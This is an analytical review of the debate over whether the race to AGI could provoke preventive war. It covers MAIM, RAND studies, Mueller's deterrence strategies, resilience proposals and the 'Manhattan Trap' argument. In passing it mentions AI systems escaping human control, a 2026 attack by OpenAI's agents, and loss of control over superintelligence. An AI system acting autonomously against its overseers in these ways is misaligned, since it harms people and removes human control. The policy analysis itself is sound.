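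The risk of nuclear escalation seems to be the strongest objection to deterrence by sabotage, and reassurance about it seems misplaced. Small acts of sabotage would probably neither provoke nuclear retaliation nor stop a determined superpower. Attacks large enough to stop it would be much closer to the acts it has threatened to answer with nuclear war.

### Where to draw the line

The critics also doubt that anyone could tell when sabotage should begin. AI improves gradually, so the leading state can advance in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that large numbers of AI systems doing fully autonomous research would be a recognisable event, and that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence. Abecassis thinks a recursion could plausibly happen too fast for states to respond. Even a slow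 one might have no obvious beginning, since AI already helps humans build its successors.

A foreign government would have to judge all this from outside, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes that difficulty its main objection. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis finds this reasoning circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation that it could detect only through those inspections. The state could threaten other targets until the rival let inspectors in, but it would then be coercing the rival well before anyone had found a dangerous project.

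Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Spies and satellites can detect factories and large buildings more easily than they can judge what a model can do. But a country that must forgo large data centres gives up many of the ordinary benefits of AI, so the RAND objection applies more strongly to this earlier line. A line around recursion would require states to give up less but is harder to monitor, and nobody in this debate has found a line that is easy to monitor and requires little sacrifice.

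### Delaney's estimate

In a review written after the replies, Delaney restates the dispute as three claims and estimates the probability that each is true. All three assume that the United States leads and China is the saboteur.

| Claim | Delaney's credence |
|---|---|
| China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China's attacks will delay American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
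| If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25 percent chance that threats or acts of sabotage will keep the United States from developing superintelligence alone. The probabilities are one researcher's judgement, and he says they depend on one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

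Delaney's numbers also imply, though Delaney does not calculate it, a chance of about 17 percent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China's sabotage causes a serious delay and the United States still refuses to back down. That refusal would not necessarily lead to nuclear war, since the United States might move its work into bunkers, or the two countries might fight a limited war and stop. But if the sabotage does cause a serious delay, Delaney's figures imply a 40 percent chance that the United States does not back down, which is a high risk to accept in a confrontation between nuclear powers.

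Delaney separates this forecast from a second conclusion, that the safest likely path is for both countries to develop AI slowly under the continuing threat of sabotage. Whether that path is desirable depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how hard it is to make superintelligence safe, and how one feels about sharing the future with China. Someone who thinks safety is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept some missile strikes to get one, while someone who expects a nuclear winter would not.

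### Prediction or recommendation

The paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang both predicts MAIM and recommends it. Wildeford and Delaney complained that they could not tell which it was doing, and the commenter who defended the paper admitted that it could have been clearer. The Center for AI Safety tells policymakers that they "must put this strategy into action", which would make little sense if MAIM were bound to happen anyway.

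The modest version of the prediction, that states will spy on a rival's AI projects and prepare to attack them, is believable. As Hendrycks and Khoja say, intelligence agencies need little reason to do this to a rival's most important technology. The strong version, that sabotage will hold back a superpower set on superintelligence, has much less support. Abecassis asked in April 2025 why the world had not already seen threats or sabotage against AI beyond export controls. Perhaps AI was not yet frightening enough, or perhaps governments were not thinking in these terms at all. Wildeford and Delaney stress how extreme it seems to bomb a data centre when training AI seems so normal. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms change, and that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930.

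The recommendation would require the leading state to leave its most valuable projects open to attack, which states do not do by default. Delaney writes that supporters of MAIM should not want American labs to reach the highest level of cybersecurity, because good security would keep China from monitoring them and push it toward missiles. Yet the paper's second strategy is nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. A lab could in principle be secure enough to keep out terrorists and still be open to Chinese intelligence, but it is hard to imagine an American president defending this to Congress. Aschenbrenner and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission were asking for nearly the opposite of what the paper recommends.

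Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers present in any race to superintelligence. That is fair for accidents, surprise breakthroughs and faulty intelligence, but following MAIM's advice adds risks of its own. A government that publishes its thresholds and prepares attacks on data centres makes those attacks easier to order, and its own hawks can press it to attack when a threshold is crossed. Talks and verification might outweigh these risks, but then most of the stability would come from arms control, with sabotage as the means of enforcement. Hendrycks and Khoja partly accept this, since they see MAIM as a way to get through some years until states can move to something more verifiable. A later variant, *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence*, goes further and builds deterrence around an international organisation that controls computing resources.

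Two of the three RAND critics have since worked on alternatives. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr favours mutual restraint and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) would make AI projects harder to cripple, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors would keep them vulnerable.

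## RAND on preventive attack and restraint in an AGI race

RAND researchers Geist and Lohn had studied how AI might affect nuclear forces, and in 2023 another RAND team asked how AI might affect the rise and fall of nations. From early 2025, their colleagues combined the two subjects and asked whether the race to AGI could itself cause a war. These later researchers write as individuals and disagree about how suddenly AGI will arrive and what it will make possible, but most think that a preventive war over AGI is unlikely and that governments should plan for it anyway.

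### Wonder weapons and instability

In February 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd published a paper that Mitre used as the basis for his Senate testimony a month later. Mitre told the senators that AGI poses five hard problems for national security. It might produce "wonder weapons", change the balance of power as armed forces adopt it, help amateurs build dangerous weapons, or escape human control and act on its own. The race to build it might also make the world unstable.

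A wonder weapon would suddenly give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Mitre's example is a system so good at finding holes in enemy cyberdefences that it could carry out a "splendid first cyber strike", leaving the enemy unable to retaliate in cyberspace. The phrase adapts "splendid first strike", nuclear strategists' old term for a disarming nuclear attack. But a country hit by such a cyber strike could still have working nuclear missiles, and its leaders could be badly frightened and perhaps cut off from their own sources of information. A weapon like this might make nuclear war more likely without protecting its owner from it.

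Mitre says the history of military innovation suggests that adopting a technology well matters more to the balance of power than making the breakthrough first. If that holds for AGI, a state that comes second can still hope to catch up, so it has less reason to attack. Mitre also treats a wonder weapon as possible and does not choose between the two outcomes. James Fearon takes a side in the collection from Perry World House and RAND, arguing that fear of wonder weapons is a poor reason for extreme policies.

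The problem of instability could arise before anyone has AGI. Mitre expects a government's readiness to act to depend on what it thinks its rival can do and intends to do, as well as on the rival's real capabilities. In a June 2025 talk, he said that progress on one of the five problems could make another worse. Secrecy is a likely example. A lab that locks up its model weights keeps them away from terrorists, but also leaves foreign governments unsure how far the lab has got. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd call the threshold of AGI "potentially unknowable", so a rival that plans to act just before it might wait too long or attack years too early.

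### When a state would attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) used political science to examine how governments would react if rapid progress toward AGI continued. After working through three scenarios, they judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms.

In issue 430 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) quotes Burdette and Demelash as saying that a state is most likely to attack when it expects to become so much weaker than a hostile rival that the rival could prey on it. The state must also believe that force can halt its decline at an acceptable cost. Their framework has four variables: the nature of the expected shift, how well different kinds of preventive action would work, what they would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

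Suppose a leader has a 50 percent chance of coming to hold each of four such beliefs. If the beliefs are independent, the chance that he holds all four is about 6 percent. But they probably aren't independent. A leader who becomes convinced that AGI will bring decisive weapons may also conclude that his rival will use them and that almost any sacrifice is justified to prevent it. If the four beliefs always came together, the chance would be 50 percent. The low estimate therefore depends on the assumption that leaders will stay sceptical of at least one of the beliefs.

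Clark also quotes the finding that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they think change will be rapid and the first state to get AGI will keep its lead. In 2024, Aschenbrenner tried to persuade Americans of almost exactly these views.

Burdette and Demelash found that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent another state's. The abstract of a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, repeats the finding. It makes sense, though most writers on the subject worry about a desperate trailing state. A state that already has AGI no longer has to guess whether the technology works. It may also have better weapons than before, and its rival may never be so weak again. The trailing state would have to attack a stronger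 opponent over a technology that might prove disappointing.

If they are right, the most dangerous period might come after the race seems to be over. The United States might have AGI, see China a year behind, and consider crippling the Chinese programme while it could, even though China would still have its nuclear weapons. The promise of noninterference that Aschenbrenner proposes would come from the government with the strongest motive to interfere, so Beijing would have another reason to doubt it.

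In July 2025 Burdette, Karl Mueller, Mitre and Lily Hoak published an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists titled "Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't". Mueller, a RAND political scientist, explains part of the reasoning in his chapter for the Perry World House collection. For AI to cause a war, it would first have to give leaders a motive, such as insecurity, hubris or confusion. Deterrence would then have to fail, meaning that the leaders decide to use force despite the harm they might suffer. Mueller thinks that discussions of AI and stability often concentrate on the motive. Many governments have hated or feared each other over the past 80 years, but wars between states have been rare.

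### Why beliefs matter more than the technology

Mueller's other 2025 paper, *Heeding the Risks of Geopolitical Instability in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (July), lists four things that advocates say AGI could give a state: military and cyber power that nobody can resist, defences that could stop even a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and the means to manipulate a rival's political system. The first two would directly threaten a rival's nuclear deterrent.

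Mueller cares less about whether AGI can do these things than about whether leaders expect it to. A government that wrongly expects its rival to build a perfect missile defence has the same motive to attack as one that expects it correctly. By the same logic, a government that dismisses a real danger will see no reason to act until it is too late. Good technical arguments that AGI cannot disarm a nuclear power will therefore prevent a war only if the leaders who might start it believe them.

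RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary reposted by an Argentine defence university, says that not knowing what AGI will be like might make the pressure on leaders to act especially strong. It might also discourage them from taking great risks against a danger when they don't know how large or how near it is. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what leaders stand to lose by waiting another year.

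Delaney expects beliefs to follow the facts more closely, at least in China. He treats China as a competent state with advanced espionage, and doubts that American AI projects will be secure enough to keep it from tracking their progress. But he notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence. If so, two governments with the same information could disagree about how frightened to be.

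Mueller therefore advises a state that leads the race not to oversell the military potential of AGI to an insecure rival. He admits that the American government has little influence over this, because companies have strong reasons to raise expectations and attract investment. Clark sees a similar dilemma for people who advise governments. Keeping policymakers uninformed about powerful AI seems crazy, but informing them may make them readier to attack. Playing AGI down in public would not solve the problem if officials privately expected it to be decisive, because Chinese spies might well find out, and the public statements would then look like concealment.

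China may not want to attack at all. Mueller suggests that it might be content to let the United States win the race to AGI, then steal or copy the technology and put it to better use. A preventive attack would spoil that plan. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could control and exploit an AGI built by a private company, in which case an attack would seem unnecessary.

### Denial, punishment and inducement

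Mueller sorts the ways to dissuade leaders from attacking into three strategies, which deterrence theorists call denial, punishment, and positive inducement. Denial means making an attack unlikely to succeed, punishment means threatening retaliation, and positive inducement means making peace more attractive by offering reassurance and rewards.

An attacker could target data centres, chip factories, power stations, the models themselves or the people who build and finance them, using anything from missiles to assassination to subtle sabotage. Denial therefore includes intercepting attacks, hiding and hardening targets, and keeping enough spare capacity to recover. The defender pays for most of this in advance, and an enemy can still attack whatever weak points remain. The more valuable a government thinks it is to get AGI first, the more it will resent security measures that slow its own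 progress.

Mueller also includes under this heading a state's own attacks on capabilities that a rival might use. He warns that such attacks could trigger a major war, so a state could start the conflict it was trying to avoid.

Threatening punishment may be cheaper, since the United States and China already have powerful armed forces. But threatening to retaliate in kind may not deter much, because a state that is losing the race might be willing to sacrifice its own data centres to destroy better ones. The defender may have to threaten more than the attacker's AI industry, and the attacker has to believe the threat. Mueller thinks nuclear weapons may strongly discourage large attacks, because even a small chance of catastrophe is frightening. Below some level of violence, however, an attacker would not believe a threat of nuclear retaliation, and the defender may not know that level beforehand.

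Governments can try to make lesser threats more credible by announcing what will trigger retaliation, but an attacker then knows how far it can safely go. They can also put likely targets near civilians, so that an attack would seem more likely to escalate. Delaney, by contrast, recommended remote sites to limit deaths. A government that put targets near civilians would be using its own citizens to strengthen its threat, and if deterrence failed, the war would probably be worse.

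Covert attacks are harder to punish. Nobody could bomb American data centres from the air anonymously, but a spy might corrupt a training run without leaving proof of who sent him. If the attacker sees only a 10 percent chance of being identified, a threatened loss of 100 is an expected loss of 10. The defender can't make up the difference by threatening ten times as much, because such large threats against small acts are hard to believe. But Mueller says that an attack subtle enough to hide will often do less damage.

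A simple inequality, which is not Mueller's, shows what each strategy tries to change. Let *p* be the chance, as the attacker sees it, that a rival's AGI will lead to a disaster of size *D*. Let *s* be the chance that an attack would prevent the disaster, and let *C* be the expected cost of attacking. An attack then looks worthwhile if

p × s × D > C

Denial lowers *s*, punishment raises *C*, and inducement lowers *p*. If *D* is 100, *p* is 0.4 and *s* is 0.5, the attacker will accept a cost of up to 20. Halving both *p* and *s* reduces that to 5, so moderate reassurance and moderate protection can together greatly reduce the cost an attacker will accept. But if an attack costs almost nothing, as hacking sometimes does, it may be worth trying even when it will probably fail, as Mueller notes in a footnote. Protection alone is therefore unlikely to stop low-level sabotage.

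Inducement could include joint AI projects, exchanges of technology, or enough openness to calm fears of American domination. Even a partnership of American allies that excluded China might help, if China thought the allies would restrain the United States. Mueller does not expect quick results, because reputations change slowly and suspicious foreigners will notice whatever confirms their suspicions. He thinks rewards work best when they continue over time and stop if the other side misbehaves. Aschenbrenner's proposal does not meet these conditions, because it is a single bargain that China would have to accept as it lost its leverage.

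The strategies also conflict. A state cannot protect its AI projects as fully as possible and also leave them vulnerable to reassure a rival, as Hendrycks and his co-authors want. Openness may reduce a rival's fear but also reveal targets. Mueller therefore favours measures that help one strategy without undermining the others, such as spare computing capacity, which gives its owner little power to attack anyone, and better tools for identifying attackers, which he considers unequivocally desirable.

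He is probably right about those tools, partly because they would help a government avoid blaming the wrong country. One drawback is that a president who can prove who sabotaged a data centre can no longer use uncertainty as an excuse to do nothing.

### Mazarr's resilient equilibrium

Michael Mazarr expects superintelligence to come through many small steps and to arrive in some fields long before others. Biology and strategy may be too complicated for a more intelligent machine to master quickly, and engineers would still have to test discoveries and build factories. He therefore thinks no single moment would give one state absolute power over the rest and force its rival to choose between war and submission, and that much of the debate focuses on the wrong event.

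He worries more about a series of smaller disasters, such as terrorists making a pathogen with AI's help or a model causing serious harm on its own. The attack by OpenAI's agents that alarmed Amodei in 2026 was roughly this kind of event. Destroying Chinese data centres would not prevent most such disasters, and threatening to do so would make it harder for the two countries to cooperate against them.

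Mazarr calls his alternative to MAIM "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Each would be open about its intentions and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it wanted to subjugate the other. The United States would collect as much intelligence as possible on foreign AI programmes and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, it would build resilience by dispersing and defending its AI infrastructure and by preparing hospitals, power grids and the rest of society to keep working during an attack or accident. It would also keep enough means of retaliation that no attacker could expect to use superintelligence against it and go unpunished.

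The promise not to attack does not solve the commitment problem by itself. If China were trailing, it would give up its threat to stop the American project in exchange for a similar promise from a state that may soon become much stronger. China would need confidence about how the United States will behave later.

Gradual progress would make that confidence easier to build. The United States could offer a small concession each year as its power grew, and China could see whether it honoured each one before the next was due. If American power grew enormously in a month, no concession made that month would be likely to be large enough, and China would have no time to learn whether the United States would honour it. Mazarr's promises are therefore most useful in the gradual world he expects, where preventive war was already least likely.

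Mazarr also wants the United States to have excellent intelligence on China's programmes while hiding and dispersing parts of its own. These aims conflict if China does the same, because each state will then know less about the other's programmes. The two states could exchange information about dangerous capabilities without revealing where their computers are, but each would have to trust what the other told it.

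Sarah Kreps, writing in the collection from Perry World House and RAND, nearly reverses Mazarr's argument. She thinks the main danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states can easily misjudge each other's capabilities and intentions, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Mazarr and Kreps both have a point, because a slow transition makes each step less frightening but gives leaders more chances to misread one. Transparency would help in either case, but speed would help only if leaders understood one another better once AGI arrived.

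### AGI Rideout

The strategy that Frelinger and Mueller call AGI Rideout depends less on guessing how fast AI will progress. They want the United States to be able to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes, and to leave later leaders as many options as possible. They do not aim to win the race or slow it down.

The name recalls a nuclear force that can survive an attack and so gives a state a secure second strike. A president with such a force can wait to learn whether a warning is real, and an enemy gains little by firing first. Frelinger and Mueller say they drew on the developments that stabilised the superpowers' nuclear rivalry.

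They would build an AI sector resilient enough that an attack would not seriously disrupt American progress. Mueller's earlier list of protective measures suggests that this might involve duplicate facilities, perhaps in allied countries, the means to rebuild what an enemy destroyed, and no single point whose loss would stop everything. They would also build military capabilities to counter a rival's fast-changing AI-enabled forces, so that a sudden Chinese advance would not tempt China into aggression or make the United States feel that it had to strike.

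The approach has a clear advantage over deterrence by sabotage because it gives neither side a reason to prepare attacks in peacetime. It might also make the United States less likely to panic if it fell behind, since the government would expect to survive a rival's breakthrough. The analogy with nuclear forces is weaker when the United States leads. A missile submarine protects its owner by threatening retaliation, but a data centre that survives an attack keeps producing the advantage that the enemy feared. China might give up on sabotage as hopeless, or it might conclude that only a much larger attack would work.

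The kind of countermeasures the United States builds against Chinese forces would therefore matter a great deal. Secure communications and better cyberdefences would make the United States harder to coerce without endangering China's deterrent. Missile defences good enough to stop Chinese warheads, or sensors that could find Chinese submarines, might also count as countermeasures, but they would give Beijing the fear of disarmament that the strategy is meant to prevent. During the Cold War, each superpower was safer when the other did not have to worry about losing its arsenal in a surprise attack, which suggests that it would also help if Washington accepted similar resilience in China.

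Resilience also competes for money with faster progress. Mueller warns that private companies may resist costly protection if they do not see the need for it. Jackson (2026), also at RAND, gives them a reason to pay for it in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. He argues that AI accidents may become so common that the winner will be whoever keeps the most benefit after paying for the damage. A country that developed advanced AI later but managed the risks better could overtake the one that developed it first.

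Jackson is writing about accidents, and training staff to deal with a faulty AI agent would not protect against a missile attack. Some of the same investments, such as backup systems and recovery plans, would help after either an accident or an attack. His argument may matter more for what it implies about coming second in the race to AGI, because leaders who think they can lose and still prosper have much less reason to fight over it.

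### How much weight "unlikely" can bear

Burdette and Demelash call the probability of war low, and Mazarr and Mueller give further reasons for thinking so, but none of the three arguments includes a numerical estimate. Without one, policymakers can't tell which measures the risk justifies. A 1 percent chance of nuclear war during the race would justify spending on resilience and regular talks with China, while a 10 percent chance might justify giving up a large part of America's lead.

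The history of deterrence supports the optimists, but less strongly than it may seem. Mueller observes that leaders dislike knowingly taking large risks in going to war, and that the harm a war between great powers would do is obvious. He also notes that Japan started a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and he finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing decisive defeat in the race might feel similarly. His chapter assumes that wars do not begin by accident, and he considers the historical evidence for this strong. However, nuclear crises are a small part of that evidence, and the false alarm of 1983 shows how a war could begin without either side deciding to start one.

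Smaller attacks could also be likely even if deliberate war is not. Mueller says they are harder to prevent because they look cheaper and easier to hide, and that a small war can grow out of something even smaller. Some may occur during wars that are not about AGI. In March 2026, while fighting the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. This is weak evidence about whether China would attack an American AI project to prevent AGI, but it suggests that militaries may treat data centres as ordinary targets.

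The optimistic case also depends on gradual progress. Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and assumed that armies and economies would need more than a few years after that to absorb it. Mazarr reported that Chinese experts mostly did not see China approaching a moment when it would be profoundly disadvantaged, though he conceded that a single clear threshold could change this. Both wrote before the acceleration that Amodei described in September 2026. If he is right, and Chinese leaders come to agree, the probability of war is higher than when most of RAND's researchers called it low.

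Planning is still sensible, as long as the plans do not frighten the other side. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* describes a familiar failure in which policymakers could see many dangerous trends coming but did not plan for the hardest versions and had to improvise. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, want to turn a polarised argument into concrete plans, including a security architecture that keeps enough stability among rivals. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game theory to suggest that shared dangers such as misuse could create conditions for cooperation.

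Some precautions make sense at almost any probability of war. Governments can get better at identifying saboteurs, remove single points of failure from their AI industries, and keep talking to each other about accidents. None of these requires China to trust the United States much. Preparing to strike first is different, because a rival that discovers the preparations has good reason to think war is more likely and may prepare to strike first itself.

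## The argument that racing itself invites attack

Aschenbrenner and Amodei want democracies to win the race because they fear what a dictatorship would do with a decisive lead. A dictatorship can fear the democracies' lead in the same way, and China and Russia have nuclear weapons they could use to act on that fear. RAND's researchers mostly treat a preventive attack as an unlikely event that governments should plan for. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that people who want to race cannot easily dismiss the risk of attack, because it follows from their own reasons for racing.

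### The trap, premise by premise

Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, and Gideon Futerman, of Oxford, start from two assumptions made by advocates of racing and, without defending either, ask what else those assumptions imply.

1. Superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers.
2. States understand this, act rationally and put their own survival first.
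3. The United States therefore cannot let China get there first. This is the case for racing.
4. By the same reasoning, China cannot let the United States get there first.
5. If China is losing the race, its remaining option is to stop the American project.

The attack would have to come before the project succeeded, because the first premise implies that nothing would work afterwards. Katzke and Futerman call such an attack preemptive, but it is preventive in this report's terminology.

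Katzke and Futerman concede that a full nuclear exchange would threaten China's survival as much as American superintelligence would. But Chinese leaders might think they could keep a war limited. They could use hackers, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories. The United States would also want to avoid nuclear war, so it might not retaliate with nuclear weapons. A strike could succeed by removing the American lead, even if the American project survived. Katzke and Futerman think a non-nuclear option might make an attack more likely because it looks safe enough to try.

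Nuclear strategists call a similar problem the stability-instability paradox. As two states become more certain that neither will start a nuclear war, each may feel freer to fight below that level. China might be wrong to feel freer, because Americans could not easily recognise its long-range missiles as non-nuclear, as Delaney pointed out. Its shorter-range missiles could reach the chip factories in Taiwan, but hitting those could start a war over the island.

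Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of war, and reject all three. First, China might not have realised what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no reason to race. Second, the United States might hide its progress, but its energy use, supply chains and the movements of its researchers would reveal a project this large. Third, China might expect to win, but that would require a race so close that neither side could pause for safety, which would rule out Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of a long lead to work on safety.

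Better security does not solve the problem either. The United States gains little from the race if Chinese spies can steal American models, because China then keeps up. But preventing the theft gives China more reason to use force, and concentrating the project at a few guarded sites makes it easier to attack because there are fewer targets to hit.

### How likely an attack is

In his chapter for the Perry World House and RAND collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage lists preventive war among the crises that unrestrained competition makes more likely. He worries mainly about pace. The superpowers had years to develop the idea of mutual assured destruction and set up talks between their armed forces, whereas AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. A government that expects to lose its deterrent soon may strike on incomplete information because better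 information might come too late. Brundage also describes a "flash war", in which automated weapons on both sides react to each other before humans can intervene, much as trading programs did in the stock-market crash of May 2010. Kreps, in the same collection, favors a faster pace.

Rendall and colleagues also oppose racing, but they doubt that leaders would risk nuclear war to stop a rival unless an intelligence explosion was evident. Aschenbrenner predicts an intelligence explosion, so these doubts should reassure people who share his forecast only a little, and people who expect slow progress more.

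The argument fails if the rival does not believe in decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studied the rhetoric of the race and concluded that people associated with the United States had constructed almost all of the story that China is racing.

Katzke and Futerman answer that the United States would then have nobody to race. This seems too quick, because Washington might want a head start in case China changes its mind, or might simply want the advantage. Building a lead over an unworried rival would be the safest kind of race, though advocates would have to follow Mueller's advice not to oversell AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that a state that races could also give its opponent a reason to do the same.

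The argument also fails if a strike could not work. A six-month delay would be enough to remove a six-month American lead, and would be easier to achieve than ending the programme. But the United States would probably hit Chinese data centres in return. If both countries lost six months, the American lead would be unchanged, and China would have started a war without gaining anything. A strike therefore makes sense only if it would set American AI back more than retaliation would set back Chinese AI. The kind of resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend would make that harder, but it would not remove China's fear of losing its deterrent, and that fear could be dangerous even if China never struck.

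### What the danger does to the case for racing

Racing might be worthwhile despite a real risk of attack. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad. A state that cares only about survival would build superintelligence in this case.

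Their example leaves out war. Suppose going ahead also brings a probability *w* of a war as bad as the other two outcomes. The United States then avoids disaster with probability 0.9 × (1 − *w*) if it goes ahead and 0.8 if it holds back, so going ahead is worse once *w* exceeds about 11 percent. Someone who agrees with Burdette and Demelash that the probability of war is low could therefore accept the argument about the trap and still want to race.

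Katzke and Futerman also argue that a race makes loss of control more likely, and that whoever controlled an American superintelligence could overthrow American democracy. If haste raised the chance of losing control from 10 to 20 percent in the example, any risk of war at all would make racing the worse choice.

Dominance may also be harder to achieve than the example assumes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that it might require AI many generations ahead of the rival's, such as level 30 when the rival has reached level 15. Theft would make such a large lead hard to gain, as would sabotage and missile strikes, which a rival about to fall that far behind would have strong reasons to try. The threat of attack therefore weakens the case for racing both by adding a possible disaster and by making victory less likely.

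These points are in some tension. If a decisive advantage is that hard to get, a well-informed rival has less reason to start a war over it. Both can be true if the rival overestimates the danger, or is unsure of it and does not want to take the risk.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that a race could provoke preventive war even if the AI does what its makers intend. Beijing might fear a superintelligence that obeyed Washington perfectly more than one that didn't. Advocates of racing tend to miss this point, and many of them hope that research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their makers intend, will make a race safe.

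### Agreements, verification and slower development

Advocates of racing often treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which both states would rather hold back and will race only if they expect the other to race. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the state that held back gets 0.

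Let *q* be the probability that the other state holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*q*, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Holding back is better whenever *q* is more than one in nine. If that is right, very imperfect inspections would be enough to sustain an agreement.

The result depends heavily on the payoff of 0 for being at a rival's mercy. Katzke and Futerman assume that this is among the worst things that can happen to a state, yet 0 is only slightly worse than the 1 for a mutual race. If the payoff is −20 instead, *q* has to exceed about 72 percent. The game is still a trust dilemma, but the states need a great deal of trust. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also end up with a trust dilemma and sensibly warn that only the order of their numbers matters much, but a negotiator cannot work out from the order alone how good the inspections must be.

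The two states may face different incentives. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a leader and a laggard whose choices depend on the risk of catastrophe and the size of the gap between them. In one of its four "strategic worlds", the leader would rather pause, but the laggard still gains by racing to catch up. The leader would then have to offer more than its own restraint to persuade the laggard to pause.

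Katzke and Futerman want a treaty that covers only superintelligence projects. Arms control often fails because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating also reveal military secrets. They expect this to be less of a problem for their treaty, because satellites can see the largest data centres and states could keep their military computing in other facilities. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices in chips would provide further checks.

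Katzke and Futerman take part of this analysis from earlier work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. In their chapter of the Perry World House and RAND collection, Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI's civilian and military uses are too hard to tell apart for traditional arms control to work. Katzke and Futerman agree about AI in general but make an exception for superintelligence. The exception holds only if inspectors can tell a superintelligence project from a large commercial one, which is doubtful when the same companies pursue both. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run, so an agreement would mostly delay its development.

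Brundage would start with shared standards for keeping humans in charge of AI, protecting the most capable models from theft, and stopping AI from helping people make weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors would account for as much of the world's computing power as possible, leaving little "dark compute" whose use nobody could explain.

Governments can take some steps without a treaty. Rendall and colleagues want them to share what they learn about making AI safe, as the United States did when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligence. But even with better safety techniques, China would still not know what the United States meant to do with an AI it could control.

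### Enforcing a halt by force

An agreement to stop racing needs a way to deal with a state that cheats. Yudkowsky proposed bombing the offending data centre. Katzke and Futerman think a treaty would need little enforcement, because states that trusted each other would not want to cheat and the prospect of war might be "enforcement enough". The second reason relies on the same danger that the treaty is supposed to remove. If China discovered a secret American project, it would have to decide whether to attack, just as it would without a treaty, and it might have less time to decide.

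Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want enforcement strong enough to deter even small violations, but admit that few concrete proposals exist beyond severe economic sanctions. They expect that cooperation with limited, agreed enforcement would not make military escalation more likely. This is believable if the enforcement is by sanctions, but much less so if it is by air strikes.

Brundage would enforce AI standards in stages, first by withholding chips and perhaps switching them off remotely, then through tariffs and embargoes. In extreme cases, where a violation had produced AI that clearly and imminently threatened international security, a coalition of complying states would threaten to use force. Brundage admits that this may look little different from a first strike. He answers that enforcement responds to a breach of well-defined standards, while preventive war arises partly because no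 such standards exist.

A government that knows the rules can avoid an attack by following them, whereas in an unregulated race it may have no way to reassure a frightened rival. Penalties that increase in steps also give a violator time to back down, although a determined one could use that time to finish its project.

But a nuclear-armed state can retaliate against an attack whether or not it broke a rule, and it will probably deny that it did. It may never have accepted the rule. If an American-led coalition threatened to bomb Chinese data centres under standards that China had rejected, Beijing would see little difference between enforcement and a first strike. Force might hold smaller countries to an agreement, but using it against the United States or China would recreate most of the original danger. Agreed rules would help mainly by making such an attack less likely.

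### The racers' best reply

The simplest reply to this argument is that China will race anyway, so American restraint would only change who wins. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain its opponent will race, but they deny that anyone can be certain.

A better reply is that threatening a rival's survival does invite attack, but a lead does not have to threaten it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to "trample" its adversaries, meaning to threaten their survival as countries. They do not claim that showing restraint is the best strategy, but an advocate of racing could adopt it. The government could make public promises that it would suffer for breaking, or write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications of its AI systems. It could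 also offer what they call foreclosure guarantees, steps that would make trampling very difficult or impossible.

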